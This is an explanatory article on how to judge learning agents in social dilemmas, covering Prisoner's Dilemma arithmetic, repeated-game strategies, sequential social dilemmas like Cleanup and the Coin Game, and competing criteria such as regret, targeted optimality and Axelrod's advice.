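# What makes a good agent in a social dilemma: criteria and objectives in multi-agent learning

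## What is a social dilemma, and why is it hard to say which agent plays it well?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but all are worse off if everyone acts selfishly than if everyone cooperates. Farmers who share an irrigation system face one every year when the channels need clearing. Digging takes a farmer a day and adds a little water to everybody's field, so each would rather stay at home, but if all stay at home the channels silt up. Real communities often cooperate well enough to avoid this. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) cites decades of fieldwork and laboratory experiments in which people cooperate where classical models of rational choice predict that they cannot.

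Computer scientists now train software agents for such situations, and they have to decide what counts as doing well. This is easy for an agent alone in its environment, which should collect as much reward as it can over the long run. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) observes that the objective is often less clearly defined with several agents. Most of the reasons for this already appear in a game with two players and two moves.

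### The Prisoner's Dilemma

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), the usual credit for the game goes to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row at the RAND Corporation in early 1950. Each player chooses, at the same moment as the other and without any binding agreement, to cooperate or to defect. Every worked example from here on uses these payoffs, with the agent's own payoff first and its partner's second ("partner" means any other agent in the interaction, friendly or not):

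| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are traditionally called the temptation to defect ($T = 5$), the reward for mutual cooperation ($R = 3$), the punishment for mutual defection ($P = 1$) and the "sucker" payoff for cooperating when the partner defects ($S = 0$). Two inequalities define the game. The first, $T > R > P > S$, means that each player earns more by defecting, whatever the partner does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. The second, $2R > T + S$, means that the players can't do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. Here, each player would alternate between 5 and 0, averaging 2.5 per round instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation.

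A *best response* is the strategy that earns an agent the most against a given partner's strategy. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0, so defection is the best response to both. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the single-round game.

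An agent's *security level* is the highest average payoff it can guarantee itself whatever its partner does. Cooperating guarantees 0 and defecting guarantees 1. Randomizing can't guarantee more than 1, because an agent that cooperates with probability $q$ averages only $1 - q$ against a defector, so the security level is 1. *Welfare* measures how well the group does, usually as the sum of all payoffs: 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 when one player exploits the other, and 2 for mutual defection. The sum doesn't reflect how the payoffs are divided, so the outcome where one player takes everything scores nearly as high as mutual cooperation, where both get the same.

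In a single round, these notions imply that a self-interested agent should defect. If both players defect, each gets its security level, and welfare is the lowest the game allows.

### What repetition changes

When the same two players expect to meet again, defecting now can leave a player worse off later. In theory, this is not enough to sustain cooperation if both players know how many rounds they will play. In the last of ten rounds, nothing follows, so both defect. Nothing they do in round nine can then affect round ten, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning runs back to round one. This argument, called backward induction, assumes each player stays certain that the other will reason this way, even after a long run of cooperation that the argument rules out. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people play long games of fixed length much as they play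 games with no fixed end, except in the last few rounds.

Most theorists therefore study games with no known last round. After each round there is a probability $\delta$ of another one or, what comes to much the same thing mathematically, the players count each payoff at $\delta$ times its value for every round they have to wait for it. Suppose the partner plays *grim trigger*: it cooperates until the agent defects once, and then defects forever. An agent that always cooperates with this partner earns

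$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}.$$

An agent that defects takes 5 at once and after that can get no more than 1 a round:

$$5 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots = 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Cooperating is at least as good when $3 \geq 5(1-\delta) + \delta$, that is, when

$$\delta \geq \frac{5-3}{5-1} = \frac{1}{2},$$

or, for any payoffs, when $\delta \geq (T-R)/(T-P)$. The weight on the next round must be at least one half. With these particular payoffs the reason is easy to see: cheating gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round, and at $\delta = 1/2$ all the later rounds together weigh exactly as much as the present one.

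Permanent retaliation is a harsh way to deter defection, and a single mistake ends cooperation for good. *Tit-for-tat* is milder. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did in the previous round. A partner can therefore defect, cooperate while tit-for-tat retaliates, and then defect again, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. That sequence is worth $5/(1-\delta^2)$, and steady cooperation is worth at least as much only when $\delta \geq 2/3$, so sustaining cooperation with tit-for-tat requires players to care more about the future than permanent retaliation does.

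Two tit-for-tat players are in Nash equilibrium if they put enough weight on the future, and two players who always defect are in equilibrium at any $\delta$. The folk theorem, a family of results in game theory, implies that many other pairs are too. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, for any fraction between 0 and 1 there is an equilibrium in which the players cooperate with each other in that fraction of the rounds. The advice to play an equilibrium strategy therefore gives an agent almost no guidance in the repeated game. An agent also can't follow it alone, because equilibrium depends on both players' strategies and the agent chooses only its own.

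### When cooperation is a pattern and not a move

A farmer who skips the digging defects by being absent, late or slow over a stretch of time, rather than by making a single choice. To study situations more like his, researchers use reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error. The agent follows a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action based on what the agent observes, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect. A discount factor, which plays the same role as $\delta$, makes later rewards count for less.

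A *Markov game* puts several such agents into one world. At each step, every agent picks an action and receives its own reward, and the current state and the actions together determine the probabilities of the next state. The single-round Prisoner's Dilemma is the special case with one state and two actions. For cooperation to survive in the repeated version, an agent needs some record of the past, either in the state or in its own memory. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) stresses that an agent that sees only the current screen cannot reward its partner's past actions. It adds that memory alone does not solve the problem, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Learners can easily reach this equilibrium. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos,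 Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), two independent learners trained on the repeated game both came to defect every time.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, extended social dilemmas to Markov games by treating cooperativeness as a property of whole policies. They sort policies into a cooperative set and a defecting set by some measure of behaviour, let policies from the two sets play each other, and enter the average long-run rewards in a two-by-two table as $R$, $S$, $T$ and $P$. If these rewards satisfy the social dilemma inequalities, the game is a *sequential social dilemma*. In Gathering, one of their games, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the other for a while, and the measure is how often an agent fires. Since this is a matter of degree, the researchers had to choose thresholds, and a policy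 that falls between them counts as neither cooperative nor defecting.

Their inequalities are looser than the two above. Besides $R > P$, $R > S$ and $2R > T + S$, they require only one of two motives for defecting: greed ($T > R$) or fear ($P > S$). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. Stag Hunt has only fear, since defecting is better only if the partner defects too, but it still counts as a dilemma in their sense. The two-by-two table also omits much of how a game works. Gathering and Wolfpack, a game in which wolves earn a shared reward by being close together when one of them catches the prey, both reduce to a Prisoner's Dilemma. Yet Leibo and colleagues describe a factor that promotes cooperation in one game and discourages it in the other.

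Cleanup, which Hughes and colleagues introduced, extends the idea to larger groups. Five agents collect apples from a field, each worth 1 point. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in a separate aquifer, and each episode starts with the aquifer so dirty that none grow until somebody leaves the field to clean it. A two-by-two table can't describe a game with five players, so the researchers compared what an agent would earn by cooperating and by defecting for each possible number of cooperators among the others. They made some agents reliably defect by removing their cleaning action, and encouraged the rest to clean by giving them a small share in the group's reward. The measurements confirmed the dilemma, which seems to come mainly from greed. If nobody cleans, no apples grow, so a lone cleaner has little to lose, but once a few others are cleaning, an agent earns more by staying in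 the field to collect apples.

For an agent that cleans some of the time, *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior of Networked Mixed-Motive Learning Agents* (2026) measures cooperation as the number of cleaning actions divided by the sum of cleaning actions and apples collected.

Under the measure in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, an agent that cleans 30 times and collects 70 apples scores 0.3. An agent could earn that score by cleaning on a fixed schedule or by cleaning only as long as the others do. The difference matters to a partner deciding whether to stop cleaning, because only the second kind of agent would stop in response.

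The Coin Game, which goes back to Lerer and Peysakhovich, has two players, red and blue, who move around a grid picking up red and blue coins. *JaxMARL* (2023), a software library of such environments, gives the rules: a player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Suppose that both colours are equally common and that each player is equally likely to be first to a coin both want. If both take only their own colour, each earns 0.5 per coin on average. If both take everything, each earns 0. If one takes everything and the other only its own colour, the greedy player earns 0.75 and the restrained one loses 0.25. These payoffs satisfy both inequalities of the Prisoner's Dilemma. However, no single step counts as the defection. A blue player walking towards a red coin may be on its way to a blue one, and its partner has to watch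 for a while to find out.

Lerer and Peysakhovich define cooperative policies as those that maximise the sum of both players' payoffs, which is natural when the players' positions are symmetrical. They acknowledge that asymmetrical games may allow several ways to cooperate, with different splits of the gains, in which case two players willing to cooperate must still settle on the same one.

### The best strategy depends on who else plays

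Suppose a designer must choose among three strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma: always cooperate, always defect, and tit-for-tat. The agent will play ten rounds against each member of some group, and its score is the total. Each pairing gives the agent the following points:

| Agent's strategy | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |
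| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |

Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, an agent that always defects scores 14, getting 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. Tit-for-tat scores 9 because it gets 0 in the first round, then defects too and gets 1 in each of the rest.

Against a group of one always-cooperator, one always-defector and one tit-for-tat player, always defecting totals 74, tit-for-tat 69 and always cooperating 60. If a second tit-for-tat player replaces the always-cooperator, always defecting drops to 38, while the other two totals stay the same. The agents being compared and the payoffs are the same in both cases, so the change in ranking comes entirely from replacing one of the three partners.

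As the table shows, the ranking reverses because constant defection scores 20 points more than tit-for-tat against each always-cooperator and 1 more against each always-defector, but 16 fewer against each tit-for-tat player. Even over a hundred rounds, the gain against an always-cooperator is 200 and the loss against a tit-for-tat player is 196, so the ranking still depends on whether partners who tolerate exploitation are about as common as partners who punish it. Tit-for-tat's wins in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments also depended on which strategies it faced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no strategy scores highest in every group of competitors. Constant defection is best if the partners ignore the past, but constant cooperation scores higher than constant defection if they all punish a single defection forever.

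A cleverer agent can partly work out whom it is facing and adapt. Until someone defects, an always-cooperator and a tit-for-tat player behave identically, so the agent has to defect to tell them apart. One such agent defects in round one. If its partner also defected, it keeps defecting. Otherwise it cooperates in round two, then cooperates for the remaining eight rounds if the partner retaliated and defects if it did not. This agent scores 48 points against an always-cooperator, 10 against an always-defector and 29 against tit-for-tat, for a total of 87 in the group where constant defection scored 74. Against one always-defector and two tit-for-tat players it scores 68, one point less than tit-for-tat. But a grim-trigger partner would respond to the opening defection by defecting in every later round, so the agent could score at most 14 points against it, compared with 30 for steady cooperation.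 The designer therefore has to decide whether the agent should probe based on which partners it is likely to meet, although the purpose of probing is to identify them.

### Why zero-sum games are easier

In a two-player zero-sum game one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, and there the question of good play has a much firmer answer. Write $u(\mu,\nu)$ for the payoff to a player using strategy $\mu$ against an opponent using $\nu$. The minimax theorem, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a central result for such games, is

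$$\max_{\mu}\min_{\nu}\mathbb{E}[u(\mu,\nu)] = \min_{\nu}\max_{\mu}\mathbb{E}[u(\mu,\nu)].$$

The left side is the player's security level, and the right side is the lowest payoff to which a perfect opponent can hold the player. Because they are equal, the game has a single value, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees that value against anyone. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with probability one third yields an average of zero against any opponent. This strategy wins less than it could against someone who always plays rock, so knowing the opponent can still help. Still, a designer can aim for an equilibrium strategy knowing that its guarantee holds whatever the opponent does.

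An equilibrium strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma can also carry a guarantee, but a poor one. Constant defection secures at least 1 point a round, and two agents that both defect each get 2 points a round less than if they had both cooperated. In other games, an equilibrium strategy carries no such guarantee. For example, two drivers on a narrow road might each choose left or right, with each getting 1 point if they choose the same side and 0 if they collide. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, both get 0, although tossing a coin would have guaranteed each an average of half a point. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) notes more generally that players who each choose a Nash equilibrium strategy may both finish below their security levels.

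According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), an agent can in principle solve a zero-sum game by training against itself, but in a game that involves cooperation, such training does not guarantee good play with humans, even with unlimited computation. There may be many conventions for cooperating, and people use only a few of them.

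Researchers who want a score therefore have to choose the agent's partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) uses background players modelled on common human patterns, including naive altruists, stubborn characters and conditional cooperators, who cooperate as long as their partners do. The agent's score depended on the proportion of the population playing jointly cooperative strategies, so the researchers did not have to weigh one player's welfare against another's. They still had to choose how many altruists to include, and in the ten-round example a single altruist was enough to change the winner.

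## What criteria have researchers proposed for a good agent?

A designer who can't know an agent's partners in advance can list conditions that a good agent should meet, then look for a learning algorithm that meets them. Economists and computer scientists have proposed several such lists. The lists agree on how to treat a partner that always defects, but differ on much else, including how to treat a partner that always cooperates.

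### Convergence to equilibrium

For years AI researchers mostly didn't state what goal their agents should meet. *Joint Action Learners in Competitive Stochastic Games* (Parashkevov, 2007), a bachelor's thesis that reviews the early criteria, infers the goal from the algorithms researchers built. Many were meant to reach some kind of equilibrium in *self-play*, where an agent faces copies of itself. Parashkevov objects that an equilibrium strategy is of little use unless the agent's partners settle on the same equilibrium, and that an agent that only seeks equilibrium never learns to profit from a partner's mistakes.

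In *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games*, Bowling and Veloso (2001) proposed two explicit properties. Both refer to *stationary* policies, which choose actions with the same probabilities in every round, whatever has happened before.

- *Rationality*: if the partners' policies settle down to stationary ones, the agent's policy settles down to a best response to them.
- *Convergence*: the agent's own policy always settles down to a stationary one.

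Rationality and convergence are defined without reference to equilibrium, but together they imply a Nash equilibrium in self-play, because both copies of the algorithm settle on policies that are best responses to each other. Bowling and Veloso's algorithm changes its policy quickly when it is losing and slowly when it is winning. It determines which is the case by comparing its current policy with the average of its past policies. They proved that the algorithm is rational but had only experimental evidence that it converges. Their longer article, *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate* (2002), proves convergence in self-play for a restricted class of repeated games.

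*AWESOME* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2007) achieved both properties for any number of players and actions. The algorithm computes an equilibrium of the single-round game in advance and starts by playing it. It then divides the game into longer and longer stretches, and after each one it checks how often every partner chose each action. If the partners seem to be playing the equilibrium, it does the same. If they seem to be playing other stationary strategies, it moves to a best response, and if they seem to be changing, it starts again from the equilibrium.

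Conitzer and Sandholm call the two properties "minimal", meaning that an algorithm lacking either one would be unsatisfactory. Tit-for-tat has neither. Against a partner that cooperates at random half the time, it also cooperates half the time and averages 2.25 a round, although constant defection would average 3. In self-play it settles on mutual cooperation, which is not an equilibrium of the single-round game. Two copies of AWESOME start at the only single-round equilibrium, mutual defection, and stay there. Each earns 1 a round, while two tit-for-tat players earn 3 each. Conitzer and Sandholm deliberately chose a single-round equilibrium as the target, since one always exists and it remains an equilibrium of the repeated game however much the players value the future.

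Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, find the demand for a stationary policy hard to justify. In Chicken, another standard game, each player dares or yields. If both dare, each gets 0, and if both yield, each gets 2. If only one dares, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1. Two agents that take turns daring average 2.5 each, but two agents using the same stationary policy can average at most about 2.08, by yielding with probability 5/6. Powers and colleagues also object that the two properties guarantee nothing against a partner that never settles on a fixed policy. Parashkevov describes an agent, built by Chang and Kaelbling, that exploits this gap in a zero-sum game. It holds one policy until Bowling and Veloso's learner has adapted to it, switches to a policy that beats the adaptation, and then repeats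 the cycle.

### Regret

Game theorists have another standard, dating from the 1950s, that concerns what an agent earns and not how it behaves. Suppose that over $T$ rounds the agent played $a_1,\dots,a_T$ and its partner played $b_1,\dots,b_T$, and write $u(a,b)$ for the agent's payoff in a round. The agent's *external regret* is the extra amount it would have earned by playing the best single action throughout, assuming that the partner's moves had stayed the same:

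$$\text{Regret}_T=\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(a,b_t)-u(a_t,b_t)\big].$$

An algorithm has "no regret" if its average regret per round falls to zero or below in the long run, whatever the partner does. Such an algorithm also earns at least its security level in the long run.

Regret is misleading here because it assumes that the partner's moves would have stayed the same. An agent that cooperates with tit-for-tat for ten rounds earns 30. If tit-for-tat's ten cooperations are held fixed, constant defection earns 50, so the agent's regret is 20. But tit-for-tat would have retaliated, and constant defection would have earned only 14. An agent that does defect throughout meets one cooperation and nine defections. Against those fixed moves, constant cooperation would have earned only 3, so this agent has zero regret and ranks above the cooperative agent, despite earning 14 instead of 30.

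The same thing happens with any partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each round in which the agent cooperates adds 2 to its regret if the partner also cooperates, and 1 if the partner defects. Regret is therefore at least the number of rounds in which the agent cooperated, so average regret can fall to zero only if the agent almost stops cooperating. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) also conclude, in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, that a no-regret requirement rules out the cooperation that two tit-for-tat players sustain.

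The assumption is reasonable in some settings. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, describe a large population whose members meet at random and see only their own matches. A player who defects today will probably not meet the same partner, or anyone influenced by that partner, for a long time, so ignoring one's effect on others is close to optimal unless the players are extremely patient. External regret therefore suits this setting much better than one where the same people meet repeatedly, such as farmers who share a channel every year.

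For small groups, Powers and colleagues suggest comparing the agent with a wider range of strategies, including ones that react to the partner. Researchers have since defined regret to account for the partner's reactions, but an agent can still make mistakes it can't undo. In an example from Powers and colleagues, the partner is either grim trigger or its mirror image, which cooperates until the agent first *cooperates* and then defects forever. Whatever the agent does in the first round, it can no longer get the best possible payoff against one of them.

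### A dispute about what the criteria are for

Shoham and colleagues argued that such results were hard to compare because researchers had run several different questions together. They identified five projects:

- computing properties of a game, such as its equilibria, by letting simulated players learn
- describing how people, animals or organisations learn in each other's presence
- finding out which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another
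- designing a whole team of agents that share a payoff
- designing one agent that earns a high reward among agents that the designer does not control

A proof of convergence may be what someone computing equilibria needs, but it doesn't show that an agent will earn high payoffs when playing with unfamiliar agents, which the last project requires.

Shoham and colleagues add that an agent among learners is also a teacher, whether or not its designer intended this. They give the following game, with the row player's payoff first:

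| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down earns the row player more than Up whatever the column player does. But a column player that learns will respond to Down by choosing Left, and the row player gets 2. If the row player keeps choosing Up, the column player learns to choose Right, and the row player gets 3. Neither rationality nor no regret accounts for this influence on what the partner learns, because rationality concerns only partners whose behavior stops changing, and no regret treats the partner's moves as fixed.

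In *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, one of the replies published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, Stone (2007) agreed that the field should clarify its goals but thought that Shoham and colleagues relied too heavily on game theory. In simulated robot soccer, each player has ten teammates and eleven opponents and must make decisions ten times a second with incomplete information. This can be formally described as a game, but Stone saw little hope of finding an equilibrium or any other optimal solution. Stone also pointed out that teaching works only if the partner learns, and that two teachers can interfere with each other. In Chicken, for example, two agents that each try to teach the other to yield will both keep daring and get nothing. Complexity is also a problem in Cleanup and the Coin Game. Researchers usually can't calculate a best response in such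 games, so they have to train an agent against a given partner and use its score as an estimate.

Fudenberg and Levine replied that economists care most about describing and predicting behaviour. They had little interest in learning rules that are in equilibrium with one another, because nothing explains why the players would start with matching rules. They agreed that convergence to equilibrium should not be the main argument for a learning rule. But they saw the five projects as partly complementary. They had arrived at one learning rule by asking what would be good advice for a single player, and they expected that rule to describe people better too.

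### Targeted optimality, compatibility and safety

Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, wrote a standard for the last of the five projects. No agent can play a best response to every conceivable partner, so the designer chooses a *target set* of partners for the agent to do well against. For any small margin $\varepsilon$, the agent's average payoff must meet three requirements:

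- *Targeted optimality*: at least $V_{BR}-\varepsilon$ against any partner in the target set, where $V_{BR}$ is the average payoff of a best response to that partner.
- *Compatibility*: at least $V_{selfPlay}-\varepsilon$ against a copy of itself. To find $V_{selfPlay}$, take the Nash equilibria and discard any that is *Pareto-dominated* by another, meaning that the other gives every player at least as much and some player more. $V_{selfPlay}$ is the agent's lowest payoff in those that remain.
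- *Safety*: at least $V_{security}-\varepsilon$ against any partner, where $V_{security}=\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}EV(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ is the security level. Here $EV$ is the agent's expected payoff when it plays $\pi_1$ and its partner plays $\pi_2$.

The agent must reach these averages with high probability, and the number of rounds it needs must not grow too fast as the designer shrinks the margin.

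Powers and Shoham gave an algorithm that provably meets all three requirements when the target set contains all stationary partners. But for that target set, an agent that always defects also meets them in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Later versions fixed this problem in two ways.

One proposal was to enlarge the target set. Powers and Shoham, in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, included partners that react to the last few rounds, such as tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat $V_{BR}$ is 3, so an agent that always defects and earns 1 now fails. But this set also contains both grim trigger and the unconditional cooperator, which an agent can't tell apart without provoking grim trigger. Powers and Shoham suggest either excluding partners like grim trigger or requiring only the best payoff still possible after a period of exploration. Under the second remedy, an agent that defects once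 against grim trigger and then earns 1 a round forever counts as optimal, because no agent could do better from that point on.

The other change was a stricter requirement for self-play. Powers, Shoham and Vu require the copies' average payoffs to be *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other outcome gives one copy more without giving the other less. Mutual defection fails this test, but unfair outcomes can pass it. If two copies both cooperate in one round out of three, and the same copy exploits the other in the remaining two, their average payoffs are about 4.33 and 1. This is Pareto efficient, and the exploited copy still gets its security level. The algorithm that Powers and colleagues built for stationary partners avoids such splits in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it looks for the outcome with the highest total payoff.

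A version called *guarded optimality* also covers games with more than two players. It divides the players into those using the algorithm, those in a target set of partners and everyone else. After an initial period of experimentation, the players using the algorithm should do as well as they jointly can against the target partners, even if everyone else colludes against them to hold their payoffs down.

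The safety requirement can leave an agent open to exploitation. In Chicken, yielding guarantees at least 1 and daring guarantees nothing, so the security level is 1. A partner that can predict that the agent will always protect its security level can keep daring. The agent then has to yield, and the partner gets 4. Powers and colleagues conclude that two agents that both meet the safety requirement can't be in equilibrium in repeated Chicken, since each would gain by becoming a bully. In tests, the algorithm in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm* earned more than its rivals against most partners, but it yielded to a program that bullied it.

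An agent that adapts well can therefore be easy to exploit. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), researchers trained an agent against a varied pool of simple strategies until it could find the best response to each within a single episode. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it alone. The new agent learned *extortion*, which means playing so that the partner's best response is to cooperate while the extorting agent takes the larger share of the gains. The extortion worked because the frozen agent played best responses, as targeted optimality requires.

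### Axelrod's advice and the lists that follow it

Robert Axelrod, who ran the tournaments that tit-for-tat won, asked how a person should behave in a social dilemma. Lerer and Peysakhovich adapt this advice for trained agents and say that an agent "solves" a social dilemma if it shares the strengths of tit-for-tat. Such an agent is

- *nice*: it begins by cooperating
- *provokable*: it tries to avoid exploitation by responding to defection
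- *forgiving*: it tries to return to mutual cooperation after a lapse
- *clear*: a partner can easily understand what it is doing

These criteria are rules for behaviour, and Powers and Shoham had criticised earlier criteria for constraining an agent's play rather than its reward. The defence is that the agent's behaviour changes which action earns the partner the most reward. If the agent reliably answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, and the partner can see this, a self-interested partner will cooperate.

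Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, begin with a shorter list. They want agents that cooperate with pure cooperators, avoid exploitation by pure defectors and give everyone else a reason to cooperate. To compare strategies, they use three measures from their earlier work. Write $S_1(X,Y)$ for the payoff of an agent playing $X$ against a partner playing $Y$, and $S_2(X,Y)$ for the partner's payoff, with $C$ and $D$ for the cooperative and defecting policies:

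$$\text{SelfMatch}(X)=S_1(X,X)$$
$$\text{Safety}(X)=S_1(X,D)-S_1(D,D)$$
$$\text{IncentC}(X)=S_2(X,C)-S_2(X,D)$$

SelfMatch is what the agent earns with a copy of itself. Safety is negative if the agent earns less against a defector than another defector would. IncentC is how much more a partner earns by cooperating with the agent than by defecting. The "prober" is the agent that opens with a defection to find out whether its partner retaliates. The strategies discussed so far score as follows in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma:

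| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | −10 | −20 |
| Always defect | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | −1 | 16 |
| Prober | 10 | 0 | −7 |

The prober earned more than the other three against the first mixed group of partners, but on these measures it is hardly better than constant defection. Two probers both defect in the first round, treat each other as defectors from then on, and never cooperate. A partner that always cooperates with a prober gets only 3 points in ten rounds, less than the 10 it would get by always defecting.

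Peysakhovich and Lerer use "safety" more narrowly than Powers and Shoham do, because they consider only defectors who want a high payoff for themselves. They acknowledge that their strategy has no general guarantee against a partner that tries to destroy value.

The next table compares the lists. "Yes" means that the list includes the criterion or that it follows from the list.

| Criterion | Rationality and convergence | No regret | Powers and colleagues | Axelrod's advice | Peysakhovich and Lerer's three aims |
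|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits its losses to a constant defector | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secures a minimum payoff against any partner | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Plays a best response to stationary partners | Yes | Yes | Yes, if in the target set | No | No |
| Does well with copies of itself | Only as well as a single-round equilibrium | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives partners a reason to cooperate | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
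| Returns to cooperation after a lapse | No | No | No | Yes | Not among the three |
| Is easy to understand | No | No | No | Yes | Not among the three |
| Cooperates with an unconditional cooperator | No | No | No, if in the target set | Yes | Yes |

Peysakhovich and Lerer count simplicity and a way back to cooperation among the merits of the strategy they built, although they include neither in their opening aims.

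### Should an agent exploit a partner that always cooperates?

The last row of the table contains a direct contradiction. Suppose the partner cooperates in every round and the agent cooperates in a fraction $f$ of them. The agent's average payoff is

$$3f+5(1-f)=5-2f.$$

Targeted optimality requires an average payoff of at least $5-\varepsilon$, so $f$ can be at most $\varepsilon/2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent can cooperate in at most one round in twenty. An agent that cooperates with cooperators has $f$ close to 1 and averages about 3, so no agent can meet both criteria. Rationality and no regret lead to the same conflict, since an unconditional cooperator is a stationary partner. A designer could avoid the conflict by leaving unconditional cooperators out of the target set, but both target sets for which Powers and Shoham gave algorithms include them.

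Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, count it as a merit that their agent exploits a partner that always cooperates. During training, their agents imagine the current situation continuing for several more steps, and two such agents learn to cooperate with each other in the Coin Game. An agent trained with a partner that always cooperates instead learned to defect all the time. The researchers present this as a sign that the agent adapts well, because defecting earns the most against such a partner.

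*Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025), a study of language models playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, treats the same behaviour as a fault. One of its measures, the "troublemaking rate", is how often a model defects after its partner has cooperated, and it is calculated only from games against a partner that always cooperates. The best response to this partner is to always defect, which would give an agent a troublemaking rate of 100 percent.

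The disagreement is partly about whose payoff matters. Exploiting an unconditional cooperator earns the agent 2 more points per round but leaves the partner with 3 fewer, so welfare falls. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the agent is judged by its own earnings or by the group's welfare.

In some populations, self-interest alone is also a reason not to exploit such partners. Over ten rounds, probing earns 18 points more than steady cooperation against an always-cooperator, but 1 point less against tit-for-tat and at least 16 less against grim trigger. If the cooperative partners are all always-cooperators or tit-for-tat players, probing earns more on average if there is more than one always-cooperator for every eighteen tit-for-tat players. Niceness earns more if partners like grim trigger are common, or if the agent will often meet copies of itself, since two probers earn 10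 points each while two nice agents earn 30 each.

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) describes a cycle known from earlier research. Tit-for-tat players allow more generous strategies to spread, and eventually unconditional cooperators. Defectors then exploit the unconditional cooperators, cooperation collapses, and the cycle starts again. This suggests that an agent that spares unconditional cooperators may help them spread and so give defectors more players to exploit. Cooperation can last, however. The researchers studied a population of selfish learners who gradually adjust their strategies to earn more against the population as a whole. The population ended in constant defection when all of them learned at the same speed, but when their speeds differed, it settled on a generous form of tit-for-tat, with payoffs close to the best the group could achieve.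 When an occasional agent drifted towards exploitation, the others became less forgiving, and cooperation survived.

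## How can an agent cooperate without being exploited?

A cooperative agent finds out that its partner has defected only when the round is over, so any willingness to cooperate carries some risk. Whether the agent ends up exploited depends on the standard, and researchers use at least three:

- *Security*: the agent never averages less than its security level, which is 1 per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Powers and Shoham's safety requirement is of this kind.
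- *Parity*: the agent never earns less than its partner.
- *Deterrence*: no partner can earn more by defecting, at any point, than by cooperating throughout.

Over ten rounds against a constant defector, tit-for-tat scores 9 points and the defector scores 14. Tit-for-tat could have guaranteed itself 10, so it falls 1 point short of security and 5 short of parity. But the defector would have scored 30 by cooperating, so defecting left it worse off. Tit-for-tat doesn't deter all defection, because a partner that knows the length of the game can cooperate for nine rounds, defect in the last and score 32.

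In a long game with no known end, the effect of the one lost round on average payoffs vanishes, so tit-for-tat's average equals its partner's. Since the two players' payoffs in any round add up to at least 2, neither average can be below 1. Tit-for-tat therefore meets all three standards if its partner cares enough about the future. Constant defection meets security and parity but doesn't deter defection, since its partner's best response is to defect as well.

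*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) calls a strategy a "rival" if it guarantees parity and a "partner" if it deters defection and cooperates fully with a copy of itself. Rivals do well in head-to-head matches, while partners do well in large populations. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent, but it won Axelrod's tournaments, which ranked strategies by their results across many matches.

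### Extortion

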